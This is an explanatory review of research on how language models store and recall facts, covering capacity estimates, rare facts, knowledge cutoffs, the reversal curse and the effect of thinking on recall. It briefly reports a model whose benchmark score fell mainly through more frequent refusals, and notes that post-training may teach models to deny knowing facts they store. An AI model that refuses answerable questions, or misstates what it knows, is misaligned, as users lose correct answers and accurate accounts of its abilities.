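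The most detailed challenge comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers, they replaced the vectors for Merkel's name with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name. On average, a fact needed about five of Llama's 32 layers and seven of Qwen's 36. These layers were often not adjacent. For over 80% of the 2,000 facts tested in each model, they also found another set of layers, usually deeper, that could produce the same answer.

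Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". Their evidence is stronger for several layers working together than for the backup routes, which they found only by interfering with the model. They say it is unclear whether a model uses those routes in normal operation. The broad outline of the 2023 account still holds, because the model finished processing the subject in the early to middle layers. Newer work such as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) also continues to treat feed-forward layers as a main store of facts.

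None of this shows which facts a model lacks. The 2023 experiments by Geva and colleagues, and those of Hase and Hochman, used only facts that the model already got right. Researchers can't trace a fact that the model doesn't store, so to find gaps they need some control over its training data.

### How many facts fit

Capacity estimates measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a fact with *n* equally likely answers takes log₂ *n* bits to store. For example, if a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the founding year takes roughly 9 bits. A model might use general knowledge to narrow the range, but it cannot work out the exact year.

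Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew each person's details at random, so a model could not infer them and had to store them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 subjects of study (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0). The pronoun added one bit, and the city of work added none because the employer determined it. The total is about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

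They then trained models from scratch on these biographies and used how well each model predicted the details to calculate the minimum it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The wording usually differed each time, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that models can answer questions about facts learned this way after suitable further training.

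In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured raw memorisation by training models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704 bits. As they added strings to the training data, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

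For a model with 8 billion parameters, these rates would give the following totals (a byte is 8 bits):

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 8 billion | 1.0 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 16 billion | 2.0 |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 28.8 billion | 3.6 |

Sixteen billion bits would hold the details of about 330 million invented people, at 48 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. This rough guess is based on a count of 20.5 billion words, but if it is roughly right, a fairly small model could store the knowledge in an encyclopedia.

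The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits are compatible because they measure different things. A model can reproduce a random string by continuing it, but to predict a detail in a biography, it has to link the detail to a name across many wordings and learn those wordings too. The higher figure is therefore a poor guide to how many facts a model could give in answer to questions. Applying it to a model with 8 billion parameters is also a long extrapolation, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had 20 million, 400 times fewer.

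Real training is also much less favourable than either experiment. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Even 3.6 gigabytes is about a two-thousandth of that. Much of the text repeats itself, so the comparison exaggerates the loss, but the model still has to leave out most of the details. The same parameters also have to support grammar, reasoning and everything else the model does.

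Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much junk text reduces the useful knowledge a model stores, using a mix of one part useful biographies to seven parts junk. With 100 presentations of each useful fact, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. If that ratio held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it would store 0.4 billion bits of useful knowledge instead of 8 billion. Even with 1,000 presentations, the models stored somewhat less than models trained without junk did with 100.

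When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned to favour text with the token without being told that it marked useful passages. The address of a reliable website at the top of each page could serve the same purpose.

Facts can also disappear after training. To save memory, operators often round a model's parameters to fewer digits. In the same experiments, rounding to 8 bits per parameter caused no loss of knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters, filled to capacity, would drop from 16 billion bits of knowledge to 5.6 billion. A compressed version of a model may therefore lack facts that the original can state.

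### Why rare facts go missing

If a model has room for an encyclopedia, its size alone doesn't explain why it lacks a fact found in one. The obvious candidate is how rarely the fact appears in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large archive of web pages might include the capital of the United States a million times. The year a provincial museum opened may appear on only a handful of pages.

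The random strings give an independent check on how much repetition matters. Morris and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training, so larger collections meant fewer repeats of each string. The model they examined reached its plateau on most collections, but it stored only about four-fifths of that amount with 4 million strings and a little over half with 8 million. Based on their reported settings, the model saw each string about 500 times in the first case and 250 times in the second. They expect that more training would have narrowed the gap. These results agree fairly well with Allen-Zhu and Li's, where 100 presentations gave half the capacity and 1,000 gave all of it.

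These results concern how much a model stores by the end of training. *MLPs are Hebbians* includes both studies, along with 2025 work by Zucchet and colleagues on how models learn facts, among those that find storage close to the best rate that theory allows, meaning that the number of parameters needed grows no faster than it must as the number of facts grows. A better training method therefore probably would not let a small model store vastly more facts.

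When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models first memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they retained less about each passage and more of the patterns that passages share. This may help explain why errors about rare subjects look so plausible. A model can learn what a museum's founding year usually looks like without retaining the year for a particular museum.

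Large models trained on ordinary web text show a similar dependence on repetition. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when the models were larger, when the text appeared more often in the training data, or when the prompt included more of the preceding text. A longer prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model must already have stored the extra text it reproduced, unless it could predict that text from the longer context.

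In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily each time model size is multiplied, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) recounts. The same year, Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking up the answer worked when the models' memory failed.

Li's own test extends this evidence to 2026. It covers 201 models and has 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from common knowledge to the founding years of obscure institutions. Among the 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. The gain was 30 points in the middle tier, but only 7 in the easiest, where even small models did well, and 2 in the hardest, where nearly all did badly. Larger models thus answer more questions about rarer facts, rather than improving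 evenly across all tiers.

Newer models did not recall more facts than older models of the same size. After adjusting for size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as quickly as general ability has for a given size. Replacing an old small model with a new one of similar size may therefore give much better reasoning but no better recall of rare facts.

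Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, as expected if facts are spread across all the parameters.

The link between model size and score is probably weaker than it appears in Li's figures, because of how Li chose the questions. Li put a question in a tier if one reference model answered it and the next smaller one did not, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model had succeeded where a larger one failed. This method favours questions on which size helps. But it cannot explain the whole pattern, because most of the 93 models were not used to choose the questions and came from many different companies.

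The scores also depend on how well a model recalls what it has stored and how often it refuses to answer, since a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Opus 4.8 only 61.9%, a drop Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals. On the WikiProfile benchmark, leading models had stored most rare Wikipedia facts but often failed to recall them. A low score is therefore good evidence of missing facts in a model with a billion parameters, especially when larger models answer the same questions, but much weaker evidence in the largest models.

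Newer models sometimes store facts that earlier ones did not. Li and a few colleagues have long asked new models about Hackergame, a yearly computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year.

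### Gaps in specialist fields

Most specialist knowledge appears in few texts. A basic rule of contract law or the symptoms of diabetes appear in countless texts, while a single judgment from a lower court may appear in full only once. We would therefore expect a model to be reliable on a field's introductory material and poor on the details that practitioners look up.

The results of Li's 345 questions about computer scientists fit this expectation. Each question asked for a researcher's subfield and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li included the second part because a model can often guess a subfield. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer both parts for researchers whose work had between 10 and 50 citations.

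From informal checks among colleagues, Li got the impression that models tended to know researchers whose work had a broad impact, but often not those with a similar number of citations spread over many minor papers. This makes sense if models are more likely to learn a name that people discuss often, since a citation in a long list of references may give little information about the person.

Coverage also differs between fields. Li left out machine learning researchers because their work is so common in the training data of leading models that including them would have inflated the scores. A developer who tests a model on machine learning questions may therefore overestimate how well it will do in other subjects.

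A test written by a model will miss the gaps it is supposed to find, because a model can only write a question with a correct answer if it has stored the answer. Li used GPT-5 to write candidate questions at several levels of difficulty, but about 82% ended up in the two easiest tiers, however hard they were meant to be. Li took most of the harder questions from databases instead.

We can't determine how much a model has failed to store about law or medicine from its high error rates alone. In HalluHard, for example, web search did not lower GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases. If missing facts had been the main cause of the errors, web search should have helped, unless the model failed to find or open the right documents.

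In medicine, correct answers also change. If a committee lowers the recommended dose of a drug, the old dose still appears in years of textbooks, articles and web pages. A model may therefore have learned the old dose thoroughly but barely learned the new one.

### Facts newer than the training data

Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. A larger model doesn't help with later events, because the training data contain nothing about them. If a city elects a new mayor after the cutoff, a model that names the old one is wrong, even though it correctly stored what was true when people wrote the training text.

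A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent its knowledge is. Researchers use the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a particular subject or source. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates this date from how well a model predicts texts from successive months. One test used *New York Times* articles up to mid-2020 and models trained on the Pile, a public collection whose last web crawl dates from early 2020. The models' predictions became worse from about that time, so the effective cutoff for these articles matched the stated one.

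News articles are the easy case, because each describes events around a fixed date. A fact that changes over time may have an effective cutoff well before the stated one. Suppose a mayor served from the start of 2014 to the end of 2022, web pages mentioned the current mayor 500 times a year, and a model's training data end in June 2023. The data would contain 4,500 mentions of the old mayor and 250 of the new one. Most changing facts have the same kind of imbalance near the cutoff. Outdated pages make it worse, since a 2023 crawl also collects pages written in 2015.

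With 250 mentions, the model may well have stored the new mayor's name but still answer with the old one, which would be a failure of recall rather than storage. LLaMA2's outdated answers could have the same cause. Putting the date in the question is one way to check. If a model names the old mayor when asked "Who is the mayor?" but the new one when asked who was mayor in March 2023, it had stored both names.

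The effective cutoff can also be later than the stated one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examines this problem because a model cannot fairly "predict" an event that its training data describe. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives October 2023 as its cutoff, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denies knowledge of events from November 2023 onward. But the paper also gives an example of a model with knowledge from after its stated cutoff, and puts the possible gap at up to a few months.

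A model's denial that it knows a fact is weak evidence that its parameters don't store it. Post-training may have taught the model to state a particular cutoff date and deny knowing about anything later, even if its parameters contain later facts. Someone who needs an event that the model cannot have stored can choose one from after its release, as long as the developer has not changed the parameters since. Even then, the model may answer correctly from its prompt, because the developer can add recent facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

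## Why do models fail to state facts they have stored?

To measure how often models fail to recall facts they have stored, researchers must test storage and recall separately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a collection of such tests for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it fails to recall.

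### Separate tests for storage and recall

One of their examples is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", follows the order of the Wikipedia text, which mentions the band first. A reverse question, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", gives the later item and asks for the earlier one.

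To test whether a model has stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and ask it to continue. A second task keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question, because assistants are better at answering questions than at continuing articles. Both tasks resemble the text from which the model probably learned the fact, so the model has a good chance of stating the fact if it has stored it.

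The recall test consists of four questions asked without the passage, two direct and two reverse. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other uses everyday language. Multiple-choice versions of these four questions bring the total to ten tasks per fact.

The model answers each question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is c / (c + i), which leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers. A fact counts as stored if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The storage test never allows thinking, while the recall test runs once with it and once without. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

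- Direct recall: the model has stored the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model has stored the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model has stored the fact but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model fails both the storage test and the recall test.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the storage test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps because it worked out the answer or guessed well.

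### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in the four main profiles for some of these models. Inference without encoding accounts for the remaining 1% or less.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
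| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, however, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having stored them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models reach stored facts.

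Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. With thinking, this gap shrank from about 21 points to 12.5.

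Everyday wording made no significant difference on average in WikiProfile, while Yin and colleagues found that LLaMA2 answered many more questions correctly when they tried several phrasings. Both findings can be true because WikiProfile compares the overall success rates of two wordings. If each wording fails on a different 10% of the facts, the rates are equal even though changing the wording alters the result for many individual facts.

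Between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to around 32%. The share of stored facts that the models recalled directly also rose with size, from about 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the three larger ones. Recall failures became more common only because the larger models had many more stored facts to recall. These figures suggest that greater size improves both what the models store and what they can access, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that it does not necessarily improve access.

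### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model needs to pass only one task for a fact to count as stored but four for it to count as known. This difference produces some recall failures by itself. Suppose that a model gets these grades for one stored fact:

| Question | Grade | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, close to Wikipedia's wording | 0.9 | Yes |
| Direct, everyday wording | 0.8 | Yes |
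| Reverse, close to Wikipedia's wording | 0.7 | Yes |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 0.4 | No |

The average is 0.7, so someone who asked one of these questions at random would get the right answer 70% of the time. WikiProfile still classifies the fact as one the model does not know. It counts a fact as stored if the model passes one test, and by that rule the model would easily count as knowing this fact.

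The effect on the totals could be large. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the Wikipedia passage, and its results on different tasks were independent, it would pass at least one of the two storage tasks for 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but all four recall questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). It would appear to store nearly everything and fail to recall a third of it, much like GPT-5, even though removing the passage made no difference. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the rule produces a smaller gap than in this example.

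GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, so it failed in both directions for only about 8%. A user who asks in the same direction as the Wikipedia text would therefore see a much lower failure rate than the headline figure. But GPT-5 still failed on direct questions for 17% of stored facts, which is a substantial recall problem because those questions ask for the same answer as the storage tasks.

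The storage figures may be slightly too high, because a passage about a band's early years in Manchester can help a model guess the club. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that seemed hard to guess, and the leading models still counted as storing nearly all the facts when a pass required a grade above 0.99. This stricter threshold rules out most lucky guesses, but a model that makes the same good guess every time would still pass. Testing models on passages about events after their training would show how often this happens.

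Models are also more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia than facts from most other sources, because developers are likely to include it in their training data and other websites copy it or repeat its contents. Even the least-viewed pages in WikiProfile are about subjects that someone considered worth an encyclopedia article. The 95% to 98% figures therefore do not apply to the details of a lower-court judgment, or to the little-cited computer scientists whom even very large models could not identify in Li's test. Models may well not have stored facts like these.

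### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can use it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, either all with the name first or all with the description first. When the description had come first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description in 96.7% of tests, but the right description for a name in only 0.1%. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for a name in 50.0% of tests, but never the right name for a description. In those failed tests, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data.

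Berglund and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified the right parent 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 resulting pairs and asked GPT-4 to name the celebrity from the parent's name. It succeeded for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Post-training may have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without any post-training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity child.

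Models likely fail to recall some facts in reverse because they learn to predict only what comes next. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce her name after his, but not his name after hers. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the model adds attributes to the vector of the subject named in the prompt. If training has linked "Pfeiffer" to Cruise's vector but not "Cruise" to Pfeiffer's, the model can't retrieve his name when asked who her son is.

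*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, compared with 0% for Llama. The two models differ in other ways, but changing only Llama's fine-tuning method raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order, unlike a famous fact, which appears many times in both. The mixture of orders in ordinary text may explain why GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions in WikiProfile was only nine points.

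Whether the reversal curse is a failure of recall depends on what the model has stored. In the multiple-choice version of WikiProfile, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude from this in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a post on the Google Research site, that the reversal curse is a recall problem. On their view, a model that can recognise Oasis among four bands has stored the link in both directions but fails to produce the name.

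Multiple choice does not establish this, because it turns a reverse question into a set of direct ones. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can use what it has stored about Oasis, including where the band first played, and compare that with the question, without needing a link from the Boardwalk back to the band. Thinking could work similarly if the model first lists likely Manchester bands and then checks each one. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

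These failures count as recall failures under WikiProfile's definition because the model can state the fact in one direction. But if the model hasn't stored the reverse link, a developer may still need to add training text that states the fact in the other order, much as they would for a fact the model has never stored.

### Facts learned in one wording

A model can also tie a fact too closely to the text in which it appeared. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li studied this problem using invented biographies like those they later used to measure capacity. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about some of those people, and tested them on questions about the rest. The models had seen the people in the test only in biographies, so they had to use what they had learned there in a new way, to answer questions.

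Allen-Zhu and Li report in a companion paper that models trained on one biography per person answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When the same details appeared in five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in shuffled order, the models answered over 96.6% correctly. Zucchet and colleagues also describe varied wording as crucial in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), because without it a model may memorise text but not gain knowledge it can use elsewhere.

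When every biography has one fixed text, the model can learn to predict the employer from the exact words before it, including the sentences about the birth date and university. A question that gives only the name lacks most of those cues. When the wording and order vary between versions of a biography, the name is the one reliable cue, so training strengthens the link between the name and each detail. Reliance on the preceding text would explain why the storage tasks in WikiProfile, which restore the words that originally came before the answer, bring out facts that bare questions do not.

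The models needed varied biographies only when the questions came after pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about some people into the training data from the start, the models answered over 85% of questions about the other people, even with one biography per person. The researchers compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model learns facts from the questions first. They consider it less practical than ordinary pretraining.

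These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for well-known facts, which appear on the web in many wordings. They are more relevant to a fact that appears on only one page, or on hundreds of copies of that page. Identical copies help a model store such a fact but do little to help it answer questions about it. A model can therefore be less likely to recall a fact than the fact's frequency in the training data suggests.

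### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require a model to recall one fact and use it to find another. To name the mother of the actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun*, a model must first identify the actor as Tom Cruise, whom the question doesn't name, and then recall that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. According to Geva and colleagues, a model's early layers add a subject's attributes. If the model identifies Cruise only in later layers, the layers that would supply his mother's name may already have run. Geva and colleagues tested only single facts, so their experiments support this explanation only indirectly.

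A model that thinks before it answers can avoid the difficulty by writing "Tom Cruise", because his name is then part of the text it processes for the next step. WikiProfile contains only questions about single facts, so the improvements from thinking on those questions must have another cause.

When a question combines two stored facts, a model may get it wrong because it failed to recall one of them rather than because it failed to connect them. If it recalls each fact 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will answer the combined question correctly only 81% of the time, even if combining the facts adds no difficulty. To isolate failures to connect the facts, a tester has to ask about each fact separately and count only the cases where the model gets both right but the combined question wrong.

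### When a more familiar answer wins

A model may have stored a fact and still give a different answer that is more common in its training data. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. For example, a model asked to name a famous physicist who was a woman might ignore the condition "who was a woman" and answer "Albert Einstein", because text about famous physicists mentions him so often.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a test for this. The tester removes the less common condition, here "who was a woman", and checks how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. If they barely change, the condition had little influence on the answer. A small change is not always a bad sign, because some conditions, such as "who studied physics", are redundant.

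*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) relates the rate of these errors to how much more common one piece of knowledge is than another. If *P* is this ratio, the error rate R follows

R(P) = α log(P / P꜀)

where α and P꜀ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The paper reports relationships of the same form for the length of the text and the size of the model. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

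Wrong answers to ordinary questions show some signs of the same effect. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. This is weak evidence by itself, because a randomly chosen wrong answer might be more popular about half the time. But 20% to 40% of the wrong answers also appeared with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer did, which a random name would rarely do. The models seem to have used a real association with the subject that was wrong for the question.

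Overshadowing may contribute to the gap between popular and rare facts in WikiProfile. A rare fact usually competes with facts that are more common, and the passage in the storage task may give the model enough detail to favour the right answer.

### Correct answers that a model almost never gives

Asking a model the same question many times can bring out a less probable answer, but sometimes it fails. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author.

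They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and a scoring method ranks the correct answer above three of the wrong ones, the knowledge score is 3/4. They scored answers in two ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Internal scores came from a simple classifier they trained to predict correctness from the model's internal vectors.

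The internal scores were better than the external ones in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the classifier then ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. An answer that does not appear in 1,000 attempts probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing on any single attempt.

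Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on different questions, so it could not have learned these particular facts from its training. But it could have learned general signs of a plausible answer, and it would sometimes rank the correct one first by luck. The result is also closer to recognition than to recall, because the researchers supplied the answer, as in a multiple-choice test. They also used only one wording per question, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that another prompt or context might bring out some of this apparently hidden knowledge.

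In other cases, the model gives the correct answer a fair probability but still outputs a wrong one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in nine Qwen and Llama assistants with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 3,000 questions and always took the most probable next token. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. They counted a commitment failure when this total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong.

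Such cases made up 16% of errors in the smallest models, but 41% in the largest Qwen model and 47% in the largest Llama model. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". However, in about 80% of these cases, the model's answer began with the same token as an accepted answer but then differed. For example, one answer was "Adam Levine" when the correct answer was "Adam Smith", and a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured "Smith".

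In the remaining cases, the model began with a token that did not fit any accepted answer. These cases made up about 3% of errors in the smallest models, 6% in the largest Qwen model and 10% in the largest Llama model. Even this count may be too high, because it included the probability of tokens that could begin many other answers, such as "C" where the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral.

Larger models have a lower rate of commitment failures, even though these failures make up a larger share of their errors. Among questions where the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2, the smallest Llama model failed on 401 of 804 (50%) and the largest on 780 of 2,068 (38%). For Qwen, the failure rate fell from 69% to 43%. The share rises because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds.

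Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to post-training, but the largest models without post-training had similar rates, 42% for Qwen and 40% for Llama. Post-training seems to have affected how confident the errors were more than how many there were. In the stricter cases, the average probability that the Qwen assistants assigned to the wrong first token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57, but it stayed near 0.3 in models without post-training.

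Another proposed cause is that the right answer's probability is split between spellings such as "Saint" and "St", so that a single wrong token ranks first. Adding the spellings' probabilities together before choosing corrected only about 2% of the stricter cases in the largest assistants. In most of them, the wrong answer was still more probable. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, for example, the first tokens of the right answer had an average probability of about 0.26 in these cases, compared with 0.44 for the wrong token. Sampling would therefore produce the right answer at most about a quarter of the time.

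## Does reasoning before answering make answers more accurate?

Thinking before answering helps a model recall facts it has stored, even when a question leaves nothing to work out, such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models trained to think could not recall directly. But thinking can also lead a model to answer when it has stored nothing, which could explain why some models trained to think have given more false answers than their predecessors.

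### What changes when a model thinks

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. Each model's parameters stay the same, so any difference comes from the thinking and not from what the model has stored. The test used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 template questions from EntityQuestions, such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

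They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A high pass@100 therefore shows that the model can produce the right answer, even if a user who asks once will rarely see it.

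Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B in some cases. The gap often widened as the number of attempts grew. If thinking had only made already likely answers more likely, the models without thinking would have caught up after enough attempts. Thinking therefore seems to bring out answers that the models almost never give without it.

In a hundred attempts, a model may also guess the right answer by luck, especially when the answer is a year. Luck matters less in EntityQuestions, where the answers are names with many alternatives. Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to think became more consistent when thinking was on, answering the same question correctly in a larger share of attempts. More varied guessing would have made them less consistent.

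Thinking could also help by breaking a complicated question into parts, but about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on the complex questions, though they had few to test and could have missed a moderate difference.

### Extra computation

To separate the effect of computation from that of content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a single attempt, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence gave lower accuracy than many copies, so switching the model into thinking mode cannot explain the whole gain.

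Meaningless text can help because the model computes new vectors for every extra token, which gives it more chances to build up information about Pennington before it answers. Studies of older models found that filler text did not help unless researchers trained the models to use it. Training models to think may have unintentionally taught them to use filler text.

On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved performance up to about 2,048 tokens, but performance declined beyond that. Filler never did quite as well as real thinking. One likely reason is that the filler is always the same, so the model can't write down a name it has found and use it to recall something else.

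On a single attempt, however, the remaining difference was small. With its own thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly reduced versions of the two sets. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to its content, but their evidence for this is pass@k over many attempts. On a single attempt, extra computation and the switch to thinking mode seem to account for most of the gain.

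### Related facts

In its thinking on these questions, Gemini tended to list candidate answers, related facts and plans for web searches that it could not carry out. It rarely worked through a chain of deductions. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether such facts help by themselves. They used a language model to extract the facts from Gemini's thinking and remove any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini with thinking off. Gemini named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler of similar length. Across both sets of questions, the facts helped clearly more than filler and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking.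 On EntityQuestions, replacing the original thinking with the list of facts worked as well as keeping the full text, which was much longer.

They call this effect factual priming. It resembles the effect of the Wikipedia passage in WikiProfile's storage test, except that the model writes the helpful passage itself.

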